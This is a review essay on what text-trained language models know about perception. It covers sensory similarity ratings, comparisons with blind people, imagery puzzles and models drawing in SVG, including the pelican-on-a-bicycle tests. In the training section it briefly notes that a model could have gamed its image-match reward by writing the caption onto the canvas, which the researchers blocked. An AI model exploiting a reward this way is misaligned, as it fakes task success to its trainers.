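A grid of digits is made of symbols, so GPT-3 had not connected "north" with a physical direction. Patel and Pavlick conclude only that large text-trained models may learn enough structure for a few examples to ground many other words. This fits the dictionary studies by Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, in which about a thousand grounded words were enough to define the rest, though in both cases the first words must be grounded by some other means.

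### Judging similarity across six senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, sounds and tastes. The models received written descriptions, such as hex codes for colours (#FF0000 is red). Each prompt included three pairs with human ratings to show the model how to answer. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with people's judgements. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had learned only from text, but Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained on images too.

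| What the pairs differed in | Correlation with people | Model | Trained on images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 | Yes |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 | No |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 | Yes |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 | Yes |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 | No |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 | No |

The models' similarity ratings also jumped for notes exactly an octave apart. Western listeners hear such notes as especially similar, even though two notes usually sound less alike the further apart they are.

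The high correlations are less surprising because the written descriptions contain clues to how similar the stimuli are. Two colours with similar codes usually look alike, and a model can place 72 decibels closer to 73 than to 75 from the numbers alone. Books about music explain the octave, and GPT-4's explanations of its ratings included octaves and frequency ratios. The words "oboe" and "quinine" contain no such clues, and the correlations for timbre and taste were much lower. Even so, the correlation of 0.54 for taste means that GPT-3.5 had learned something from text about which flavours people confuse.

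GPT-4's correlation of 0.57 with human ratings of consonants was about as high as this test could detect. When Marjieh and colleagues split their human raters into two halves, the halves correlated at only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch.

GPT-4 improved on the older models about as much for pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14) as for colour (0.15). If it had learned about colour from images, the improvement should have been largest for colour. Marjieh and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to better training on text.

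They also asked GPT-4 to name 330 colours in English and in Russian, choosing from 15 names. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 used them for different groups of colours, much as Russian speakers do. The colour codes were the same in both languages, so the difference came from the language of the prompt. GPT-4 still differed noticeably from people in places. It most often chose "turquoise" for 46 colours, whereas English speakers did so for only 15.

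### Rating words by sense

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues covered a much wider vocabulary of about 4,400 words. They used two existing surveys in which people had rated words on 18 scales. Seven scales were non-sensorimotor, such as how good or bad a thing is and how exciting. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a thing like a flower by smelling it. The other five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to two models that had learned only from text, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, and to two that had also learned from images, GPT-4 and Gemini.

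The models' average ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.5 on most of the non-sensorimotor scales. GPT-3.5's correlation reached 0.90 for ratings of how good or bad a thing is. The correlations were significantly weaker for ratings related to the senses and actions.

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agree among themselves:

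| Model | Trained on images? | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also combined the scales in each group to compare which words people and models treat as similar. For example, "pasta" comes out closer to "noodles" than to "roses". The GPT models were only slightly worse on the senses than on the non-sensorimotor scales, but far worse on actions. The Google models were about equally bad on the senses and actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about bodily movement than about sights and sounds, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body.

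These ratings measure something different from sensory knowledge. A model can give "flower" the right score for smell if it knows that people smell flowers, even if it knows nothing about what flowers smell like. A model could also know a lot about colours and still misjudge how people use a five-point scale. This may partly explain why GPT-3.5 did well at some of Marjieh and colleagues' comparisons but badly at rating words by sense.

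Xu and colleagues also looked for an effect of training on images. They measured how closely people's ratings on each scale follow their ratings for vision. The correlation is 0.69 for how easily people can picture a thing, but close to zero for taste. They then checked whether the image-trained models had improved most on the scales that correlate most strongly with vision. The strength of the correlation explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

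The comparison can't isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. The results for taste suggest that these other differences matter too, since images can't convey taste directly. On the person-by-person measure, GPT-3.5's agreement with people about taste was 2.79 standard deviations below human agreement, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) likewise reports that larger GPT models rate words more as people do, although GPT-4o gives higher ratings than people for hearing, touch and sensations inside the body.

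### What people born blind know about appearance

People born blind know a good deal about colour. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that yellow was a texture, but a four-year-old blind girl studied in the 1980s understood that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many blind people share sighted people's associations between colours and adjectives, such as red with "hot".

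In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, but blind people's piles showed no such groups.

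If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should do best at whatever is easiest to describe. Kim and colleagues measured ease of description by how briefly and consistently sighted people could label their own piles. Colour was by far the easiest to describe and shape was the hardest, so the results were the reverse of this prediction.

Kim and colleagues argue that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. Colour doesn't follow from kind, since swans and polar bears are both white but not closely related. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted participants said that hippos have bare skin. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich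 and a giraffe has the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference worked better than sight for sharks. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

Blind people may do better with shape than with colour because they have felt round and long things, so a description of an animal's shape refers to something they know by touch. They have no such experience of colour. This is another possible explanation, which goes back to Locke, and Kim and colleagues could not fully exclude it. If it is right, we can learn little from blind people's success about a text-trained model, which has never touched anything. If they succeed by inference, a model could do the same once it had learned from text which kinds of animals there are and what features each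 kind usually has.

Animals may also be an especially hard case. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* compared how blind and sighted people gesture about and describe various objects, and found the largest differences for animals.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. Half the objects, such as a fairy tale book, benefit from being colourful, and each had a similarly shaped partner that doesn't, such as an instruction manual. Individual blind people's estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of individual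 people, blind or sighted.

The researchers also looked at how much more colourful each group judged one object of a pair to be than the other. On this measure, GPT-4's judgements correlated with blind people's at 0.60, but their correlation with sighted people's, 0.23, was not significant. With only 30 pairs, this is only a hint that the model's knowledge resembles that of people who learned from language.

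When blind people explained their answers, they often mentioned what an object is for. They said, for example, that colours "grab a kid's attention", or that a manual has to be easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4 gave similar reasons, but it also began one explanation with "Most I've seen". Such phrases are common in text by sighted writers, so a model's explanation of an answer is poor evidence of how it reached that answer.

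It is also unclear whether GPT-4 was trained only on text. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained exclusively on text, while Marjieh and colleagues and Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as trained on images. A model that accepts only text as input may still have been trained on images, so its results may not show what can be learned from language alone.

### Mental imagery without pictures

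In a task psychologists introduced in 1989, people imagine turning a capital D 90 degrees to the left and attaching a capital J to the middle of its underside, then name the resulting object. Most people who get the answer, an umbrella, say they pictured it. Many have thought that nobody could solve the task without something like a mental picture.

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave 60 such puzzles to language models, entirely in words. They took 12 from the original study and wrote the other 48 so that the models could not have memorised the answers. A hundred people each attempted 15 of the puzzles, listening to recorded instructions without drawing anything. Because a shape can reasonably look like several things, other people scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it described the final figure, and the researchers averaged these scores with their own.

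| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

McCarty and Morales report that all four leading models beat people, but o3's result (p = 0.0067) does not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0028 that they set to allow for the number of comparisons.

They think that the models solved the puzzles by manipulating language, and that mental imagery may not require pictures. Some of their other findings support this. GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 to 2.04 when they allowed it only minimal reasoning before answering, so working through the steps in text made a large difference. When o3 could generate an image at each step, its score dropped to 2.77. People's scores did not correlate significantly with how vivid they said their mental images were, and the one participant who reported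 no imagery came fifth out of a hundred.

McCarty and Morales also consider that the task may depend more on spatial relations than on pictures. Finding the umbrella requires keeping track of which part is on top and where the J is attached, and a list of positions might be enough for that. The comparison with people is also somewhat unequal, because a model that writes out its reasoning can refer back to each step. The human participants had to keep the figure in their heads, and some would probably have scored higher with a pencil.

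The study provides good evidence that a model can solve these puzzles by writing text, but not that it can learn to do so from text alone. The models that beat people had all been trained on images as well as text. Qwen 3, which was trained only on text, did worst, and none of the openly available models reached the human average. Lack of image training may not explain Qwen 3's result, since Qwen 3 VL, which was trained on images, was not significantly better.

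### Prompting a model to see or hear

A model may also have learned more about appearance than it normally uses. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave text-trained Qwen3 models only the captions of pictures and sound recordings, and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. The researchers averaged each model's internal activity as it continued the text. They then compared the result with a vision model trained only on images and an audio model trained only on sounds, using the neighbour score from Huh and colleagues' work on the Platonic representation hypothesis.

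Compared with a neutral prompt, the instruction to see brought the largest Qwen3 model's representations closer to the vision model's and further from the audio model's. The instruction to hear had the opposite effect. Larger models responded more strongly to the matching instruction.

For example, given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" and a neutral prompt, the model wrote about where the dish was popular. The caption's nearest neighbours included captions about a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When the prompt asked the model to see the dish, it described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were captions about other plates of food.

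The improvement depended on what the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues measured its activity on the caption, before it had written anything, the instructions to see or hear made the match worse. Replacing the sensory words in the model's text with neutral ones also reduced the match, as did appending ten random visual words to a caption. The model had to supply details that suited the thing in the caption, and it could have learned those only from text.

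The scores come from collections of about a thousand items, and Koepke and colleagues object that such small collections test only coarse similarities. Wang and colleagues therefore also checked whether the instruction to see would help with a practical task. A small vision model wrote captions for a set of images, and a text-trained Qwen3 model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about the images from the captions alone. Asking it to imagine the scene raised its overall score from 64.78 to 67.14. The gain is small, and such prompting can help only with details the model can infer from the caption. If a caption mentions an omelette, the model can guess that the picture contains something yellow, but it can't know which side of the plate the omelette is on.

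## How well can language models draw what they can describe?

Drawing in code is a more demanding test of what a model knows about appearance than rating words or answering questions, because every part needs a definite position. Here is a cat's head in SVG, on a canvas 100 units wide and 100 units high:

```
<circle cx="50" cy="60" r="30"/>
<polygon points="26,42 42,31 27,18"/>
<polygon points="74,42 58,31 73,18"/>
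```

The circle is the head, centred at (50, 60) with a radius of 30. The triangles are the ears, with their bases on the upper rim of the head and their tips at (27, 18) and (73, 18). The numbers depend on one another. For example, the ear corner at (26, 42) lies on the rim because it is 24 units to the left of the centre and 18 units above it, and 24² + 18² = 30².

Moving the left ear up by 15 units leaves a gap of about 11 units between it and the head. The vertical axis also causes mistakes, because vertical coordinates in SVG increase down the page, so 18 is higher up than 60. Someone who forgets this might add 42 to 60 to put the tips of the ears 42 units above the centre. The ears would then hang under the chin, with their tips off the canvas.

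Describing a cat's head correctly requires none of these numbers, but to draw the cat, a model has to choose numbers that fit together, usually without seeing the picture they produce. Most people who can sketch a cat would struggle to draw one this way.

### Early GPT models

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft drew attention to language models' ability to draw by presenting a unicorn that an early version of GPT-4 had produced in TikZ. One unicorn shows that a model can sometimes draw, but not how often or which things. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) investigated this with thousands of prompts. Some described arrangements of simple shapes, others named one of 1,000 common objects, and the rest were 1,000 captions of photographed scenes. The researchers gave these prompts to GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5, the older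 of which they call Davinci. Each model wrote drawing code using Processing, TikZ, and two Python tools, matplotlib and turtle. Llama 2, GPT-J and GPT-2 could not reliably write code that ran.

Sharma and colleagues treat all the models as text-only, but GPT-4 may have learned from images, so the GPT-3.5 results are more reliable evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

To score the drawings, they used CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, which rates how well a picture and a caption match. For each drawing, they ranked all the captions of the same kind by this rating and recorded where the right one placed. A score of 100% means the right caption ranked first, and chance would give 50%. With 1,000 scene captions, a score of 95% would mean CLIP rated about 50 wrong captions above the right one. These scores correlated at 0.82 with people's judgements.

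Cipriano, Zini and colleagues (2026) found in *SVG-Score* that CLIP is much less sensitive to the kinds of mistakes in the cat example. They changed one kind of detail in each caption for 200 SVG pictures. Changing a number or reversing a spatial relation hardly affected CLIP's ratings, and changing colours affected them only slightly more. Replacing the picture with a few coloured circles lowered them sharply. So a high score in the earlier study is reasonable evidence that a drawing resembled the right thing overall, but weak evidence that its parts were in the right places.

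The models did best with shapes and worst with scenes, though they managed some difficult scenes, including a birthday boy with a car-shaped cake and a black and white cat beside a computer monitor. For scenes with several objects, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate in Processing and TikZ than in the Python tools, so a poor drawing could partly reflect the choice of programming language.

The models had trouble with prompts that asked for several shapes in a particular arrangement. They often drew only part of a scene and were poor at textures, precise outlines and contact between objects. Davinci's drawings were often coarse, especially in the Python tools. Every model drew digits poorly in every language.

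Sharma and colleagues also gave models their own code back up to 20 times, each time saying that it did not represent the object accurately and asking them to do better. GPT-3.5's drawings improved until they were almost as good as GPT-4's, and they were better than the best of 20 independent attempts. GPT-3.5 could not see the picture and was not told what was wrong with it, so the improvements must have come from knowledge that it already had but had not used in its first attempt.

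### Recognising people's drawings

The same study tested the opposite skill, recognizing a drawing from its code. People had two minutes to draw an object or scene in a program that recorded their strokes as Processing code. The researchers discarded drawings that CLIP could not match well with their captions. They then showed a model the code for each remaining drawing and asked which of five descriptions fitted the drawing.

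| Model | 162 objects | 113 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 23% | 21% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% |

Only GPT-3.5's result for scenes is clearly better than guessing. GPT-4, the best at drawing, did no better than chance with either kind.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that models can fail to recognise things they draw very well, whereas people can recognise whatever they can draw. But the models were tested on people's drawings rather than their own. In code, a person's freehand strokes become a long list of coordinates, without the comments and tidy shapes that a model usually writes. The drawings that the models failed to recognise also tended to be unusual depictions. The comparison therefore shows that a model can draw a typical cat without being able to recognise every cat in code, but it does not show that a model would fail to recognise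 a cat it had just drawn.

Finally, Sharma and colleagues tested whether the models' drawings could help train a vision network. They blended about 80,000 of the drawings into 1.3 million pictures and trained a network on them, then froze it and added one layer that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The resulting system sorted 36% of photographs correctly, compared with 4% for an untrained network and 56% for one trained on real photographs. However, a network trained on abstract patterns from human-written programs reached 45%. Pictures evidently don't have to depict anything to help a network learn to recognize photographs, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate the drawings were.

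### Drawing things upside down

A model might draw a good house because it knows how the parts of a house fit together, or because it has seen a lot of code for houses. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations. They asked models to use Processing to draw 100 things that have emoji, each in its usual orientation and also flipped upside down or rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. The models were not allowed to use commands that rotate a finished drawing.

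Someone who has worked out the upright drawing can flip it using only subtraction. On the canvas with the cat, each vertical coordinate y becomes 100 − y. The centre of the head moves from (50, 60) to (50, 40), and the tip of the left ear from (27, 18) to (27, 82).

The researchers turned the drawings back before showing them to four people, who judged whether each one matched the object. The table gives the percentage judged correct when the prompt encouraged the model to reason step by step:

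| Model | Upright | Flipped | Rotated 90° | Rotated 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86% | 51% | 47% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Claude 1.3 | 34% | 15% | 30% | 12% |

GPT-4 usually interpreted the instruction correctly. When the researchers also asked for a line along the top of the picture, it moved the line to the correct place 99% of the time for flipped drawings and 87% of the time for rotated ones. But it often left the object upright, such as a house or a penguin, and with others, such as a cake and a unicorn, it had trouble drawing anything meaningful. Its score fell most for objects with a usual orientation, from 93% for upright drawings to 21% for drawings rotated 90 degrees. For objects without one, the score fell only from 76% to 70%.

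In a related test, Wu and colleagues described a room with three objects in different compass directions and asked GPT-4 for the objects' coordinates. When the vertical axis pointed down, as it does in Processing and SVG, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in 98% of rooms. When the researchers swapped north and south, it did so in 71%. When they swapped east and west or rotated the compass, it did so in 24% or fewer, compared with about 17% for guessing. Swapping north and south may have been easier because some software, including matplotlib, has a vertical axis that points up.

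These results suggest that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar layouts. The results are less encouraging than Patel and Pavlick's finding that GPT-3 named directions almost as well in rotated worlds, though GPT-3's scores were low in both cases. Wu and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-4 was only reciting from memory. About half of its transformed drawings were correct, and models that did well at the usual version of a task also tended to do better at the unusual one. Wu and colleagues also accept that people with little time might do worse under unfamiliar conditions.

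### Counts, textures and depth

By 2025, models had improved enough for researchers to test finer details. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SGP-GenBench, a set of SVG tests. One part has 3,200 prompts that combine everyday things, including cats, and specify attributes such as colour and texture, spatial relations, or a total of three to ten objects. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each drawing out of 100.

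| Model | Attributes | Spatial relations | Numbers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 86.2 | 80.3 | 89.4 | 84.8 |
| o3 | 78.1 | 76.0 | 78.8 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2 | 72.2 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.2 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 45.4 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.3 | 6.4 | 16.1 | 8.8 |

For attributes, a drawing scored 100 if everything was recognisable and had the right attributes, 50 if everything was recognisable but the attributes were wrong or unclear, and 30 if only the attributes seemed right. Because of this partial credit, the scores are not percentages of correct drawings.

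The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to write code. Training on images was not enough to do well. GPT-4o was trained on images but scored lower than DeepSeek-R1, which learned from text.

Models generally did worse at textures than at colours. A colour in SVG is a single setting, whereas the shine on a metal apple requires extra shapes. They also did worse at arranging objects in depth than on a flat surface. SVG paints later shapes over earlier ones, so to draw a cat behind a sofa, a model has to write the code for the cat first. If a prompt asked for three apples and four bananas, a model might draw seven things but the wrong number of each fruit. GPT-4o scored 86 for the total number of objects but only 26 for including all the right kinds of object in recognisable form.

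### Training a small model to draw

Chen and colleagues also trained the weakest model in the table, Qwen-2.5-7B, to draw better. For each of about 95,000 captions, the model wrote several SVG programs. A renderer turned them into pictures, and a network called SigLIP, which had learned from images and captions, compared each picture with its caption. The reward was

r = f · ½ (1 + cos(t, v)),

where t and v are SigLIP's vectors for the caption and the picture, and cos(t, v) is 1 when they point in the same direction. The factor f is 1 if the code produces a picture and 0 if it doesn't. Training then made programs with above-average rewards for their caption more likely, and the others less likely. The researchers gave no reward to programs that contained SVG text, because a model could otherwise have earned a high reward by writing the caption on the canvas.

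The model's overall score rose from 8.8 to 60.8, higher than DeepSeek-R1's. It learned to build things from more parts. Early in training, it divided a motorcycle into four parts and put them in roughly the wrong places. Later, it used eight parts and positioned them accurately. It also began to add unrequested details, such as sprinkles on a cake. Chen and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the model from an early stage of training would need at least a million attempts for its best drawing to match those from later stages.

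Qwen-2.5-7B never received a picture during this training, but its rewards came from a network that had. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can learn to draw this well from text alone. But the reward was only one number per drawing, so it could be higher for one cat than for another but couldn't specify where the ears should go. I think this makes it likely that the model already had much of the necessary knowledge and lacked practice turning it into coordinates.

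### A pelican riding a bicycle

The best-known drawing test is an informal one that the programmer Simon Willison started in October 2024, when he began asking every new model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) explains that he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that models had no such SVG files to learn from. He started with 16 models. One drawing by Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the bicycle as two circles joined by a triangle, and the pelican as a grey oval and a circle with a beak like a yellow banana.

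A year later, models still differed widely on unfamiliar combinations. *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark* (Willison, 2025) describes a project in which Tom Gally gave 30 unusual prompts to nine leading models. For a butterfly inspecting a steam engine, Gemini 3.0 Pro drew a good engine with a butterfly near the chimney, while DeepSeek V3.2 drew a floating brown pill. For a sloth steering an excavator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew the best excavator but a blobby sloth, and Grok Code Fast 1 drew a green alien standing on grey blocks.

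By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had drawn what Willison (2026, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*) thought was the best pelican so far. In November 2026, Willison (2026) found little to criticise in GPT-6.2 Astra's best drawing, which had a good bicycle and a pelican with a hooked bill, a pouch, feet on the correct side of the frame, and one wing on the handlebars. In Gemini 4 Carbon's best drawing, the pelican wore a sailor hat and had a fish in its basket.

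Because the test is famous, companies might have trained their models on pelicans riding bicycles. If they did, a good drawing of one would be weak evidence of what else a model can draw.

### Cats, pelicans and other animals

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, checked for this in July 2026. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models each drew all 48 combinations three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings. Four were American (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max). Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action in each drawing from 1 to 5.

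Cats were among the best-drawn animals. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight, and all seven models drew cats, whales and raccoons better than pelicans. Leading models can now draw cats, so the minimal cat ChatGPT drew in January 2023 is no longer a fair example of what language models can do.

Part of the reason may be that cats are easy to draw from the front. A second model recorded which way the animals faced, and 52% of the cats faced neither clearly left nor clearly right, compared with none of the pelicans. A cat's face is symmetrical, so a model that puts one ear tip at 27 on a canvas 100 units wide can place the other by subtracting 27 from 100. It can't do this for a pelican in profile, which isn't symmetrical.

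Bicycles came second from last among the vehicles. The judge found a missing or detached part, such as a pedal or a piece of the frame, in about two-thirds of the bicycle drawings. Planes came last, partly because some models took "plane" to mean a flat surface and drew an animal standing on one. No boat, scooter or skateboard got a rating below 3.

The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. That low rank doesn't rule out special training, since the combination may be hard to draw. Castillo therefore estimated whether any model drew pelicans, bicycles or the two together better than expected from its other drawings and from how difficult each combination was for all the models. Of the 21 estimates, only Gemini's advantage with bicycles was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.022), and chance alone would produce about one such result. But the test could easily miss an advantage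 of less than about 0.6 points on the five-point scale.

He also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle faced right, and no other combination faced right every time. But 81% of all the bicycle drawings faced right, as did 78% of the pelican drawings, so this is not very surprising.

The study can't detect whether a company trained its model on SVG drawings in general, because that training would improve the model's drawings of every combination. Willison (2026) says he knows of SVG-specific work only at Google. If a model did have such training, its drawings would be better evidence of skill in SVG than of what it learned from ordinary text.

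Using a single model as judge is another weakness. Castillo did not check how often GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same rating on a second run, and did little to align its ratings with people's. He points out that a bias in its ratings towards one company's style would raise the scores of all that company's drawings equally, so his comparisons within each model would not change. That defence works for the question about special training, but the ranking of animals could still be wrong if the judge rates cats more leniently than herons.

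The figure for faulty bicycles also deserves some caution. *SVGEval* (2026) tested how well multimodal models judge SVG drawings and found them between 69% and 89% accurate on yes-or-no questions about defects. Their largest errors in rating quality concerned spatial layout and structure, which matter most in a bicycle.

### What models still draw badly

Willison's posts from the second half of 2026 record the faults that remain in newer models' drawings of the pelican on its bicycle:

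| Model | Month in 2026 | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | No wheels on the first attempt |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | July | Frame in pieces and handlebars attached to nothing |
| Muse Glimmer | August | All the parts present but jumbled |
| Mistral Large 4 | October | Both pedals in front of the frame |
| Muse Wonder | October | One bar missing from the bicycle |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | Both legs on the same side of the frame |
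| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Pouch slightly out of line with the beak |
| GLM-5.4 | November | A frame that doesn't look as if it would steer |

Most of these drawings were good apart from the fault, and nearly all the faults concern how parts join or which part is in front. To put a leg on each side of a bicycle, the code must draw the far leg before the frame and the near leg after it. For the bicycle to be able to steer, the bars of its frame must meet at the right points, just as the cat's ears must meet its head. The leading models now rarely have trouble drawing the animals themselves.

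These are one person's impressions, usually of a single drawing at each setting, and Willison (2026) calls his test "deeply unscientific". They do show that the same model's results can vary widely. Claude Opus 5's second drawing was better than its first, which had no wheels. DeepSeek V4 Flash drew a much better bicycle when Willison raised its reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. Gemini 4 Hydrogen drew a markedly better pelican when it wrote about 31,000 tokens instead of 5,000. But more effort doesn't always help. At its highest setting, Claude Fable 5.2 used up its 128,000-token limit without producing a picture.

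Small models are still far behind. In May 2026, Willison (2026) tried several versions of a small IBM model and got mostly abstract collections of shapes. The smallest version drew the best bicycle, and the largest drew something that looked slightly like a pelican.

Hy4 Preview, which the Chinese company Tencent released in August 2026, is one of the better recent tests of what text alone can teach, because it accepts only text. Willison got it to draw a recognisable white pelican with a large orange bill and webbed feet on the pedals of a red bicycle. But a model that can't take images as input may still have learned from SVG files, including ones that people or image-trained models made while looking at the rendered image.

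## Does a model connect a word with the code that depicts the thing?

A model could draw a cat on request with only a loose connection between the word and the code, if the request simply triggers a routine for writing code that draws cats. If the connection is closer, the model should also be able to produce the word "cat" when given unlabelled code that draws one. Researchers can also look inside a model for a single internal state that both the word and the code activate.

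### Naming a picture from its code

Sharma and colleagues ran an early test of the reverse direction, in which GPT-4 did no better than guessing when it tried to recognise people's drawings from code. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?*, built a much larger test, SGP-Bench, with 1,085 SVG pictures in 19 categories. GPT-4o looked at each rendered picture and wrote four multiple-choice questions about it, which people then checked. The models being tested received the code and the questions but not the pictures. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

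In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 67%, and the weakest model scored 29%. *InternVL3.5* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives newer scores of 77.5% for GPT-5 and nearly 70% for two of the open models.

| Kind of question | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the picture shows | 38% | 51% | 68% |
| Colour of a part | 82% | 89% | 92% |
| Shape of a part | 65% | 76% | 82% |
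| Number of parts | 58% | 58% | 73% |
| Further reasoning | 39% | 53% | 69% |
| All questions | 58% | 67% | 77.5% |

Questions about what the picture shows are the most relevant here, and in 2024 they were among the hardest. Questions about colour were the easiest, probably because SVG code specifies colours explicitly. If a question asks whether a dog's collar is red, blue, green or yellow, and only one of those colours appears in the code, a model can choose it without working out which shape is the collar.

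Some other questions can also be answered without a picture. Qiu and colleagues drew two orange circles of clearly different sizes, arranged like a famous illusion in which the circles are equal. The resemblance misled OpenAI's o1 when it had to pick the larger circle from the image. It answered correctly from the code, where it only had to compare two numbers.

A model might also have seen the same SVG files in training, along with text about them. To test for this, Qiu and colleagues shifted and slightly rotated the pictures by rewriting their coordinates, which changes nearly every number in the code but not what it depicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell only from 67% to 65%, so the model probably wasn't recalling answers attached to particular strings of numbers. However, the rewritten code kept the same shapes, order and colours, so the model could still have recognised a familiar file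 from them.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same answer to different versions of a picture, and most models did so more than 80% of the time. But consistent answers can still be mostly wrong. One of the most consistent models, at 95% for shifted pictures, was a small version of Google's Gemma that got only 32% of the original questions right.

Leading models come close to full marks on a newer test, *Graphic-Design-Bench* (2026). It used 300 SVG files from design templates, including icons, illustrations and decorative borders, again with four options per question. From the code alone, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 94% of questions about what a graphic depicts or what it is for. Gemini 3.1 had the best score on visual properties, such as the main colour or the number of shapes, at 87%. Questions about meaning were easier than those about visual detail, the reverse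 of the 2024 results. The two tests use different pictures and questions, so we can't tell how much of the change is due to better models. Icons may also be easier to identify because designers draw them in conventional ways.

### Handwritten digits

A bicycle in code has recognisable parts, such as two equal circles side by side with lines between them, but a handwritten digit does not. Qiu and colleagues made SVG versions of 1,000 handwritten digits, in which each pen stroke appears as an outline. A "1" is therefore a long, thin loop, which a model has to tell from the rounder loops of a "0". People recognise these digits at a glance in a picture. Working from the code, GPT-4o got 13% right and five other models got between 10% and 11.3%, while guessing would get 10%.

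Cai, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation on LLMs' Visual Understanding Ability Using SVG for Image-Text Bridging*, had found something similar with GPT-4, which scored 20% without examples and 24% with one. But when they fine-tuned Vicuna, an open language model, on labelled digits in SVG, it recognised 99.1% of new ones. It still recognised 93% when they changed the colours of the digits and backgrounds, while a vision network trained on ordinary images of the digits fell to 33%.

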